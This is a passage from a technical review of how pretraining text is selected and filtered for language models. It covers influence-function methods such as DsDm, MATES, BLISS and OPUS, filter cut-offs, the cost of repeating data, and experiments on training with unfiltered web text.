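- **Removing:** train again without the document and compare the two models.
- **Reweighting:** count the document's loss 1 + *ε* times instead of once, and measure how fast the target loss changes as *ε* moves away from zero.
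- **Changing the mixture:** switch from one set of weights on the training data to another, so that some text comes in as other text goes out.

A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the model is a single number, *θ*, trained on 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each point is half its squared distance from *θ*, training sets *θ* to the mean, 3. The target set contains only the number 2, so the target loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.

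| Change to the data | New mean | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 6 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| Give the 6 1% more weight | 3.01 | +0.010 |
| Replace the 6 with another 2 | 1.67 | −0.444 |
| Replace the 6 with another 1 | 1.33 | −0.278 |

The 6 appears harmful in every row, but the benefit of dropping it depends on what replaces it. A filter that must deliver a fixed number of tokens always replaces what it drops, whereas most influence methods estimate the effect of reweighting. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one of these changes does not justify making another.

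### The influence formula

Measuring the effect of removal exactly would take one training run per document. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate it from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training document *z* on a target example *z*′ as

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

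where *L* is the loss at the final parameters. With *n* training documents, removing *z* changes the loss on *z*′ by about *I*/*n*. A positive value means that the document was helping.

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training document. It lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and so which way the document pulls the parameters during training.
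- *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters leave their final values. Multiplying by its inverse turns the document's pull into a movement. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, a weak pull moves the parameters a long way, and where the loss is steep the rest of the data hold them in place.
- ∇*L*(*z*′) is the gradient of the loss on the target example, which turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the target loss.

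In the toy case, the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, the Hessian is 1, and the target gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The influence is −3, and dividing it by the number of data points, three, gives an estimated change of −1. The true change was −0.375.

The estimate is too large because of two errors that only partly offset each other. The formula moves the mean only to 2, but the real mean falls to 1.5 because removing a point also gives the others a larger share of the total. The formula also treats the target loss as a straight line with the slope it has at 3, although the loss levels off as the mean approaches 2 and rises again below 2. Both errors shrink when each point is a small part of the data. With a hundred copies of each number, removing one 6 lowers the loss by 0.00998, and the formula gives 0.01.

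This error is negligible for a single web page, which is a tiny share of a pretraining set. The formula's assumptions that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction cause more trouble. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train to convergence. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *H*, which makes the matrix invertible but shifts the result away from the effect of removal. Even retraining without the page gives a noisy standard for comparison, because training twice on the same data with different random choices also changes the loss.

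### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with one billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore compress each gradient, typically to a few thousand numbers, and replace the Hessian with something simpler. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three replacements:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature by setting *H* to the identity matrix. A document scores well if its gradient points the same way as the target's.
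- **TrackStar** replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records which components of the gradients tend to be large together, across both training and target examples. Dividing by this matrix reduces the weight of directions that nearly every text shares. It takes one extra pass over the training data.
- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing two million numbers instead of 10¹². It also takes one extra pass, and in theory it is the most faithful of the three.

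Even without a Hessian, calculating a gradient for every document in a web pool takes a lot of compute. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) tried LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, to select data for a 410-million-parameter model. The selection took about 38 times as much compute as training the model.

A datamodel predicts a trained model's loss from which documents were in its training set. In the linear version, each document has a fixed weight, and the predicted loss is the sum of the weights of the documents included. A researcher could in principle find the weights by training many models on random subsets and fitting a regression to their losses. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) had 217 million candidate passages from C4, so they instead used a method called TRAK to estimate the weights from compressed gradients.

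### Selecting with datamodels

DsDm, the method of Engstrom and colleagues, then averages each passage's weight over the examples in the target set and keeps the passages with the lowest averages, because training on them should reduce the loss most.

DsDm tested its selection method on 125-million-parameter models trained on six billion tokens, choosing data separately for four tasks: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Jeopardy (trivia) and a set of algorithm problems. The method improved on random selection in all four. Its models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with ten times the compute. Smaller selections did better than larger ones, which suggests that the ranking contains more information than a division into good and bad documents.

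A fastText classifier and DSIR, Xie and colleagues' resampling method, used the same target examples as DsDm but did not consistently beat random selection. For SQuAD, they chose encyclopedic prose that looked like SQuAD's passages, while DsDm chose text such as a garbled buying guide for leather sofas and a dictionary entry followed by nonsensical example sentences. DsDm also rejected some text in question-and-answer form, and training on the rejected text gave worse results than random selection. A text's resemblance to a task is evidently a poor predictor of whether it helps a model learn that task, at least for models this small.

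To train a general-purpose model, Engstrom and colleagues used LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together as the target and tested on other benchmarks. The resulting models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, did as well as models trained on randomly selected data with twice the compute.

Yu and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they ran DsDm with LAMBADA as the only target. DsDm raised a one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine tasks from 46.4% to 46.7%, and selection added 25% to the training compute. The narrower target may explain part of the difference.

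### Measuring influence during training

DsDm scores the pool once, from a fixed model. MATES instead updates its scores as training proceeds, and it replaces the formula with a direct measurement:

1. Train the main model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a copy of the current model, train it for one step on a single document, and measure its loss on the target set before and after. The fall in loss is the document's score. Repeat this from the same starting point for a sample of documents.
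3. Train a small model, BERT, to predict these scores from the text.
4. Use the small model to score the available pool, and draw a fifth of the documents at random, favouring those with high predicted scores.
5. Train the main model on the selection for another 10,000 steps, then return to step 2.

The measurement in step 2 needs no Hessian, but unlike the influence formula, it captures only the immediate effect of training on one document for one step. It leaves out how later training might build on that step or undo it.

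For a one-billion-parameter model, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. The 160,000 measurements in a full run therefore took 14 hours on eight GPUs, compared with four days of training. Most of the compute for selection went into step 4. Running BERT takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the main model, so selection's share of total compute fell from 21.7% at 410 million parameters to 11.5% at one billion.

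With LAMBADA as the target and 25 billion training tokens from C4, MATES raised average accuracy from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8% in the smaller model, and from 46.4% to 47.5% in the larger. Gains of this size are within the variation between random seeds that Magnusson and colleagues found, although the larger model improved on all nine tasks. The larger model also reached the final accuracy of random selection with 43% of the compute, including the compute used for selection. At the same size, selecting documents by QuRating's educational ratings gave 46.9%, and SemDeDup, which removes documents with similar meanings and uses no target, gave 47.1%, so most of the gain was available without estimating influence.

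The scores changed greatly during training. At 10,000 steps, the highest-scoring document in a sample of 80,000 was a retelling of a biblical story, but by 20,000 steps more than 6,000 others scored higher. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked near the top at 20,000 steps and fell to around 23,000th by 30,000 steps. When Yu and colleagues trained the small model on measurements from a single checkpoint, its predictions never correlated above 0.5 with scores measured at other stages. When they updated the small model regularly, the correlation reached about 0.7 and the selected data produced a better model.

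The choice of target had little effect on average accuracy but changed which tasks the model did better on. In a short final stage of training, selecting for FLAN, a varied collection of instructions, gave 45.1% on ARC-Easy and 56.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Selecting for LAMBADA gave 42.2% on ARC-Easy and 59.1% on BoolQ.

### Interactions between documents

DsDm and MATES both assume that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. This assumption can fail badly, as it does in the toy case. Removing the 6 lowers the target loss by 0.375, and removing the 1 raises it by 1.5, so under that assumption removing both would raise it by 1.125. Removing both actually lowers the loss by 0.5, because the remaining 2 matches the target exactly.

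Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, found that this matters in practice. Selection by individual scores and selection by measured group effect began to disagree after about a hundred documents, less than a single batch in modern training. Their method, Group-MATES, trains the main model on one document and then a second, and measures the combined effect on the target loss. A small model learns to predict that effect from the two texts. Its formula starts out as

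influence of the pair = *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

where *a* and *b* are the predicted influences of the two documents and *s* is the similarity of their embeddings, from −1 to 1. Training then adjusts the formula's constants. If the documents are nearly identical, the second adds almost nothing. If they are unrelated it counts in full, and if *s* is negative it counts for more than it would alone. In one pair that strengthened each other, the first text used the greatest common divisor to solve an equation and the second defined the term. The small model predicted overlap between documents well but often missed the strongest cases of mutual reinforcement.

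Comparing every pair of documents in a web pool would take too much compute, so the method sorts them into 10,000 clusters and considers interactions only within each cluster.

The tests used text that had already passed through the *DataComp-LM* pipeline, including its quality classifier. Average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing, were:

| Selection | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
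|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Influence scores can therefore still help after a classifier has removed the worst text. At the smaller size, removing the interaction term lowered the score to 22.7, the largest drop from removing any component tested. At the larger size, the lead over MATES was only 0.4 points, too small to show that interactions still matter.

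### Looking further ahead, or selecting at every step

In *BLISS*, Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that MATES's one-step measurement misses effects that build up over many steps. They also object that its pretrained BERT brings in outside knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from influence.

BLISS trains two small models from scratch. A score model assigns a weight to each training document, and a proxy model, which stands in for the main model, trains on the weighted text. The method then adjusts the score model so that its next set of weights will lower the proxy's loss on the target set. Calculating this adjustment again involves an inverse Hessian, but only the proxy's, and a few steps of gradient descent give an approximate answer. An additional term keeps the proxy's predictions close to the main model's, and removing it lowered average accuracy by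 1.4 points.

With a 160-million-parameter proxy and a one-billion-parameter main model, BLISS scored 47.9%, against 47.5% for MATES. Hao and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the data they had selected for the one-billion-parameter model. After 15 billion tokens, it scored 49.0% with BLISS and 47.6% with MATES. However, MATES had already led by 0.7 points after the first round, when both runs used random data, so a 1.4-point gap between single runs is weaker evidence than it looks. BLISS used slightly less total compute than MATES but more peak memory.

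OPUS goes the other way and selects documents at every training step. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, start from the fact that modern training does not follow raw gradients. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, rescales and sometimes mixes their components, so a document whose gradient points in a helpful direction may move the model somewhere else. OPUS scores the movement that the optimizer would actually make:

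score(*z*) = *η*⟨*u*, *g*⟩ − *η*²⟨*u*, *G*⟩.

Here *η* is the learning rate, *u* is the document's gradient after the optimizer's rescaling, and *g* is the gradient on the target set. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The first term raises the score of documents that would lower the target loss. In the second term, *G* is the sum of the rescaled gradients of documents already in the batch, so this term lowers the score of documents that repeat them. The method draws documents at random, favouring high scores, because *g* comes from a small sample and is noisy.

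A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb averaged 41.75% on ten benchmarks when OPUS selected its training data and 40.29% when the data was selected at random. The scoring added 4.7% to training compute. When OPUS could choose only from lower-rated FineWeb-Edu pages, those with a score of 3, its model still beat those trained on selections from pages scoring 4 and 5. But the target set consisted of the 30 million tokens of web text most similar to validation examples from the same ten benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from preparing the model for those particular tests.

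The next table compares the methods in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. DsDm, MATES and BLISS were tested on the same nine tasks, with the same training data and random baseline, so their scores can be compared directly. Group-MATES and OPUS were tested on other tasks, so each of their scores can be compared only with the random score in its row.

| Method | Random selection | Influence-based selection | Extra compute, relative to training |
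|---|---|---|---|
| DsDm, as run by Yu and colleagues | 46.4 | 46.7 | 25% |
| MATES | 46.4 | 47.5 | 13% |
| BLISS | 46.4 | 47.9 | 11% |
| Group-MATES | 29.5 | 30.7 | 7% |
| OPUS | 40.3 | 41.8 | 5% |

### Do the scores find the right documents?

Benchmark scores might improve even if the influence estimates are inaccurate, since a rough ranking could help for other reasons. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates more directly. They chose a property, such as a point of grammar, and removed every training sentence their filters identified as having it. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the remaining data. If only the first model got a test item right, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and an accurate influence method should rank them highly.

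The models were GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One property was the correct use of words such as "anymore", which fits in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". At 5.6 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy on such pairs from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

For each item, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and examined the top ten. The share that had the property varied widely, even with the best method for each case:

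- up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars");
- up to 51% for "anymore" and similar words, and for word order in questions;
- 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself";
- 35% for facts, such as a country's capital, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia.

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, found relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, because they contain words such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse elsewhere. The ranking method put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because the two versions of a statement differ only in the answer, so it was in effect searching for "France"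 rather than "Germany". It did much better when it could search with the whole correct statement.

Earlier research on tracing facts, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, was less favourable to influence. In the TrackStar study, BM25, a keyword search method, was better at retrieving text that states a given fact. An older study taught a model new facts and also found keyword search better than a gradient-based method at identifying the examples responsible. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

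These results are less damaging than they appear, because a model may have learned a fact from text that doesn't state it. Removing the sentences that linked two names, along with many that mentioned only one of them, lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, so the models must have been getting many answers right in other ways. Of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for a fact in the Wikipedia model, an average of 66% mentioned only one of the two names, and such sentences can make an answer more likely without stating it. Similarly, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" is indirect evidence for how reflexive pronouns work.

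However, some of the top results were clearly artefacts. About 22% were fragments with no main verb, such as a place name and a date. The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length to stop a few extreme ones from dominating, and this gave very short texts too much weight.

The experiment used one random seed and one model architecture. It also tested influence on individual answers, whereas filtering depends on the average effect on a whole target set, where errors for single items may partly cancel out.

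### Predicting influence on code

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, examined MATES's other weak point, the small model that predicts the scores. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code and used problems from seven programming tests as the target.

First they measured the one-step influence of 20,000 code samples directly. Over five repetitions, further training on the higher-scoring half generally gave better results than training on the lower-scoring half. The measured scores therefore contain useful information, although a comparison with random selection would have shown more clearly how much a developer would gain by using them.

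They then followed the MATES procedure for a full run, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict scores for the rest of the data. Its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.16 at most, compared with about 0.7 in the original MATES experiment. Quadrupling the number of measurements to 80,000 made almost no difference. Models trained on the selected code did no better overall than models trained on random code, even though the target problems came from the same tests the researchers used for evaluation.

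One likely reason is that different data helped on different tests. Influence scores for DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, correlated negatively (−0.11 to −0.38) with those for three versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Average influence over such tests is harder to predict than influence on LAMBADA alone. A sample's text was also a weak guide to its influence. Code in a test's own programming language was no more helpful on average than code in other languages, but its scores varied more, so it included both the most useful and the most harmful samples.

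Perplexity and GPT-4o's educational ratings did not identify the influential samples either. Average influence fell slightly as the educational rating rose from 1 to 4. This is a reason not to assume that a quality rating measures usefulness for code, but it does not show that influence is the better guide, because Xing and colleagues did not train comparison models on data chosen by perplexity or by rating.

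Influence on code also changed during training. Scores measured after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.56 with scores at 40 billion and only 0.26 with scores at 100 billion. The ranking became more stable later, with a correlation of 0.69 between scores at 80 and 100 billion tokens. Strongly harmful samples were the most consistent, so a filter that removes them might need updating less often than one that selects the best samples.

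### Past influence and future value

This kind of drift is central to the argument of Matlin and colleagues' November 2026 position paper, which reports no new experiments. Influence on a finished model measures what a document contributed in the past, but a developer choosing data needs to know what it would contribute next. That depends on the model's current state, the rest of the mixture and the amount of training left. An explanation of fractions may teach a model a great deal early on but nothing after a hundred similar pages, and a text on algebra may become valuable only once the model has learned fractions. Giving more weight to the most influential past documents could therefore repeat lessons the model has already learned.

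MATES, BLISS and OPUS therefore measure influence again as training proceeds. Matlin and colleagues object that such a ranking is useful only for the run that produced it. They would rather use influence to find out why certain documents help, turn the explanation into a general rule, and apply the rule to new text with a small classifier that needs no gradients. The explanation must be tested separately, because influential documents may share a topic, source and style, and only one of these may matter. In a study of toxic output they discuss, deleting the most influential documents had little effect until the researchers narrowed the cause to particular tokens.

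Whether this is worth the compute is an empirical question, and they propose a way to settle it:

1. Train a model of 410 million or one billion parameters on a 10-billion-token discovery set, and compute influence at ten checkpoints.
2. Find a property that distinguishes helpful text, test it in short training runs, and build a classifier or token filter for it.
3. Use the result to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool, and train a new one-billion-parameter model on them.
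4. Train rival models on data chosen by perplexity, quality classifiers, similarity to the target, and methods that adjust the mix of sources.
5. Give every rival the same total compute, including all the compute spent on discovery. A rival that spends less on selection can use the remainder for more training tokens or for tuning its mixture.

Each method is run with at least three random seeds, and the test tasks differ from those that guided the discovery. To succeed, the influence-based rule must beat the best competing method by a statistically significant margin on the target ability, without lowering accuracy elsewhere by more than about half a percentage point or raising perplexity by more than 1%.

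Step 5 strictly counts all the compute used to discover the rule against one training run, although a rule that works on new text could serve many runs and spread that compute across them. A rule that narrowly loses by this standard might therefore still be worthwhile if reused. Matlin and colleagues nevertheless accept the standard, and would consider their position refuted at that scale if the rule failed to beat the best rival for two different target abilities.

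## How much text to discard

A scorer only puts documents in order, and the developer still has to decide how far down the list to go. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of its pool, while half was a common choice in the perplexity experiments. The case for a strict cut-off rests on four premises:

1. **Limited compute:** the training run is too short to use the whole pool.
2. **Unequal value:** some documents teach the model more per token than others.
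3. **A sound ranking:** the scorer puts the more valuable documents first.
4. **Enough good text:** what remains can fill the run without too much repetition.

In Li and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter tests, a training run used 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion. Compute was the limit, and the run could use less than 2% of the pool. Many developers have far less text relative to their compute. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German model with a budget of 100 billion tokens and a core of only 28 billion tokens of dense, informative text. That budget allows either one pass over broader web text or about 3.6 passes over the core.

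### When a stricter filter selects worse text

The ranking can fail even when there is plenty of text. Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) filtered Common Crawl with a classifier like GPT-3's, at settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao processed more raw text at the stricter settings so that every model had 40 gigabytes of training data. The average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 13 tasks still rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered data scored below at least one other.

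Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The classifier had learned to recognise pages similar to those in OpenWebText2. Selecting for that similarity helps to separate decent pages from junk, but a very strict filter selects for similarity more than for quality. To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise text similar to a collection of books, and applied it to each training set. The share of book-like text held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

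Later filters could be much stricter before accuracy suffered. The best filter in *DataComp-LM* keeps a tenth of the documents that reach it. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with most reference sets, accuracy on science questions kept rising as they tightened the cut-off. The point at which stricter filtering stops helping therefore depends on the scorer and the test. Gao did not expect the thresholds in the 2021 experiment to apply to other classifiers or datasets.

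### The price of repetition

If a filter leaves less text than the run needs, the model has to train on the same documents several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of this repetition by training more than 400 models with up to nine billion parameters. Training for a few epochs raised the loss very little compared with training on the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

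They summarised the results as an amount of effective data, meaning the fresh text that would have been equally useful:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − exp(−*r*/*R*\*)),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *r* is the number of epochs after the first, and *R*\* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

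Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether filtering was worth the repetition it caused. They had 178 billion tokens of C4, which is already fairly clean, and trained 4.2-billion-parameter models for 84 billion tokens. Keeping only the quarter with the lowest perplexity required repeating the data for nearly two epochs, and it improved scores on 19 language tasks. Aggressive deduplication required four epochs and did not help. Filtering was more effective on a noisier dataset, and they advised developers who are short of data to filter only such datasets.

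Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. Suppose a model trained for four epochs on 100 million tokens reaches the same loss as one trained once on 355 million. The 300 million repeated tokens were as useful as 255 million fresh ones, so each was worth 0.85 of a fresh token. In their experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs of 300 tokens per parameter.

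Their results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. With the number of distinct tokens fixed at one billion, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. When the number of distinct tokens grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

For models with 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss compared with fresh text followed a simple rule:

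Δ*L* = 0.0203 × *z*¹·⁰⁷ bits per byte, with *z* = (*R* − 1) × *N*/*U*,

where *R* is the number of epochs, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of distinct tokens. This rule gives a rough price for a strict filter. Suppose a pool holds exactly as many tokens as the run needs, and the run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Each halving of the retained fraction then doubles the number of epochs, but the loss rises much faster:

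| Retained fraction | Epochs | Extra loss from repetition, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.012 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.29 |

A filter is worthwhile if the better text lowers the loss by more than the amount in the last column, which is easy at two epochs and very hard at 16. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the effective-data formula. However, they used only one training recipe, and a better one can reduce the harm from repetition.

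### Cut-offs that depend on compute

The best cut-off balances the gain from better text against the harm from repeating it, so it should loosen as runs get longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs, a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fitted best. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million samples, when the model had seen each retained pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

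"Scaling Laws for Data Filtering" models the value of an image-caption pair as halving after a fixed number of repeats. Under this model, the top tenth of the pool starts with the highest value, but after four epochs it is worth less than a first pass over pairs ranked between the top 30% and 40%. For ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the paper estimates from its curves that the best fraction to keep is 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, 20% for up to 350 million and 30% for longer runs.

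These numbers don't apply to language models. Training on image–caption pairs compares each caption with many images, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that in a pool ten times larger, training on unfiltered data might take many more epochs to match the results of training on filtered data.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, studied the trade-off in language models and got a result more favourable to strict filters. They compared a rule-filtered version of RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which contains the roughly one in ten of those documents that a classifier selected. With a suitable training recipe, ten epochs on the smaller dataset gave better results than one epoch on the larger one, at several levels of compute.

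The main change to the recipe was stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained for 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline:

| Epochs | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
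| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With standard settings, repeating a tenth of the text ten times lowers performance by 6.1 points. Doubling the weight decay reduces the drop to 2.7 points. An apparent shortage of good text can therefore be partly a problem with the training settings.

Fang and colleagues held compute fixed in this comparison, so they trained on the larger dataset for only one epoch. They expected the result to reverse if data were much scarcer than compute, since a developer could then repeat the larger dataset too.

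They also varied the number of copies of each document, and the best rule depended on the size of the pool. When they chose 138 billion tokens from 3.8 trillion, taking one copy of each top-ranked document worked best. When they chose the same number from a pool of only 280 billion, which contained many duplicates, taking up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest worked best. This graded schedule scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for the two simpler rules, but the difference is small and each score comes from a single model.

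### Training on the unfiltered pool

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto dropped the assumption that compute is limited and looked for the lowest loss a dataset could produce with any model size and any length of training. Their title alludes to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and they suggest that hand-designed filters may eventually perform worse than simpler methods that make better use of compute.

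The researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the pool behind *DataComp-LM*, which had not been filtered for quality. They trained models with 15 million to seven billion parameters, and tuned the length of training and the weight decay. They measured the average loss on three kinds of English text: cleaned web pages, FineWeb-Edu and synthetic textbook-style writing.

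On the smallest sample they compared the full pool with five filtered versions:

| Filter | What it keeps | Retained fraction | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
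| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave worse results than any of the five filtered sets. As compute increased, the pool overtook them one by one, and for models with at least 330 million parameters it finished ahead of all five. This happened earlier for larger models. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37. For the smallest model, the pool never overtook all five sets. That model's loss on the pool was still falling after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs, but the pool seemed unlikely ever to overtake the sets from the four looser filters.

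The English filter rejected more than 70% of the pool, and all three validation sets were in English. Even so, keeping the rejected text, much of it presumably in other languages, helped large models predict English once they had trained long enough.

The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is hardly enough to train any model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The full pool and the looser filters still did better, given a large enough model and enough training. Scores on three benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern as the losses but were much noisier.

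### Why junk may do little harm

These results would be hard to explain if most of the raw web were harmful to a model. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of bad text to the 670-million-token pool. One kind was random strings of words drawn from a list of 10,000 invented ones, such as "htb" and "hqovl". The other was additional web pages with all their words shuffled.

Both random strings and shuffled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse. Random strings harmed larger models less, and a small amount, equal to 20% of the pool, even seemed to help slightly. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the model trained on the pool alone, except for the one with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page still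 shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from the words of "The capital of France is Paris", in any order, that France and Paris are connected.

The shuffled text did hurt performance at the start of a document. A model has no context before the first token to indicate whether the words will be in order, so the advantage disappeared on that token.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also found that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the data. But they found that loss does not fully determine how well a model performs on later tasks, so noise that barely affects the loss may still harm that performance. This is a reason for caution about Mohri and colleagues' findings, which rely mainly on loss.

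Their explanation for the difference between small and large models is capacity. A large model may be able to handle bad text with parts of its network that do not interfere with the rest, while a small one has to share. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear one that must learn several tasks at once. Its rank *r* limits how many independent patterns it can represent, and its lowest possible error is

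σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where the σs measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. Suppose ordinary text contains one pattern of strength 2 and junk contains an unrelated one of strength 3. A model of rank 1 minimises its total error by learning the junk, which leaves an error of 4 on ordinary text. A model of rank 2 learns both, and the junk costs it nothing.

The proof assumes unlimited data and inputs that reveal which task they belong to. It shows how junk can become harmless, but not why training on discarded pages would improve a model. The shuffled-word test is better evidence that it would, because it suggests that models can learn something from even very poor text.

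False statements are a different matter, because they can look just like true ones. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it, however large it is. Mohri and colleagues derive a formula for when a filter helps in such cases. If *p* is the share of relevant text that is right, and the filter keeps a fraction *t* of the right text and *f* of the wrong text, the loss on the question falls by

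−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*).

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text than of the right text. Suppose it keeps 10% of the right text and 5% of the wrong. The loss then falls by 0.22 if 60% of the relevant text was right to begin with, but by only 0.03 if 95% was, so filtering helps little on subjects where the web is already reliable.

To see how reliable it is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. Each medical genetics question had on average 2.80 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. The balance was even better in astronomy, college biology and world religions. They picked subjects with rare keywords to make the search easier, and these may attract less misinformation than subjects like diets or elections.

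### From small pools to all of Common Crawl

The 670-million-token pool is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Common Crawl, and the amount of training needed before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text grows faster than the pool. For a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool beat the best result obtainable from RefinedWeb after about one epoch with 670 million tokens, three epochs with two billion and ten epochs with ten billion. An 80-million-parameter model also did better on unfiltered text with the smallest pool, but had no prospect of doing so with the largest. After more than a hundred epochs the loss can start rising again, so a model that has not done better on unfiltered text by then may never do so.

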